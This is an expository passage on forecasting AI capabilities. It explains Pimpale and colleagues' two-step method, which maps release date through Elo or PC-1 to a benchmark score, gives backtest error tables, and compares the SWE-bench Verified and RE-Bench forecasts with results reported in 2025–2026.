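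*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' figures with time horizons based on benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons are estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than direct METR measurements. With an estimate for the best models on 1 September instead, the ratio to OpenAI's figure was 133, so the size of the correction depends heavily on which estimate it starts from. Real requests may also include some that nobody could complete, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

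### Forecasting benchmark scores in two steps

A forecast of a benchmark score has a clear verifying observation, because testers can run the benchmark when the new model arrives. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made such forecasts with a chain of two formulas:

$$\text{capability}=c\times\text{date}+d,\qquad \text{score}=\sigma(e\times\text{capability}+f)$$

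The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The date is a model's release date, and the capability measure is one of two general ratings, Elo or PC-1. Elo is based on people's votes on Chatbot Arena, and PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

Putting the first formula into the second gives an S-shaped function of the date, the same form as a direct forecast, so the intermediate step does not make the forecast more flexible. It does change which data determine the curve. For direct forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues fitted the curve only to models that had set a new record. For two-step forecasts, they used all the models to fit the conversion from capability to score.

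The conversion can also hide errors, as a wind turbine's power curve does, because even a large error in forecast capability has little effect on a score near the top of a benchmark. If an error adds 0.5 to the value inside σ, a score of 50% becomes 62%, but a score of 95% becomes only 97%.

To test the method, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted the formulas to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it, and so on. They also tried forecasts based on the amount of computing used in training. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for record-setting models on six benchmarks.

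| Method | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Adding an intermediate step improved the forecasts in three of the four cases, but using Elo as that step made the forecasts from training computation much worse. These results are based on few record-setting models, and some test periods were as short as two months. Pimpale and colleagues chose release date and Elo for their real forecasts because both were available for almost every leading model.

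A February 2025 paper predicted January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. It made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best agents, which have more elaborate software. In November 2025, the developers of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent, reported 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that same month.

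| Type of agent | Forecast for January 2026 | Reported in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | 74% |
| Best | 87% | 81% |

The forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high, which is less than the typical error in the backtests. The forecast for simple agents was about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might underestimate models trained to reason at length before answering, because nearly all their data came from older models.

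Progress on RE-Bench may also have been faster than forecast. The forecasters predicted an average score of 0.73 for January 2026 and expected agents to match the expert score of 1 around December, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was already passing nearly all of METR's attempts at the harder RE-Bench tasks. But METR's pass rates are on a different scale from the forecast scores, so they do not show exactly when agents reached the expert level.

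Fixing both SWE-bench forecasts required correcting the conversion from Elo to score separately for simple agents and for the best agents. Both forecasts relied on Elo ratings predicted from release dates, so raising those ratings would have improved the forecast for simple agents but made the one for the best agents worse. Adding a fixed number of points to both final scores would have had the same effect. Fitting the separate corrections required scores from the newer models.
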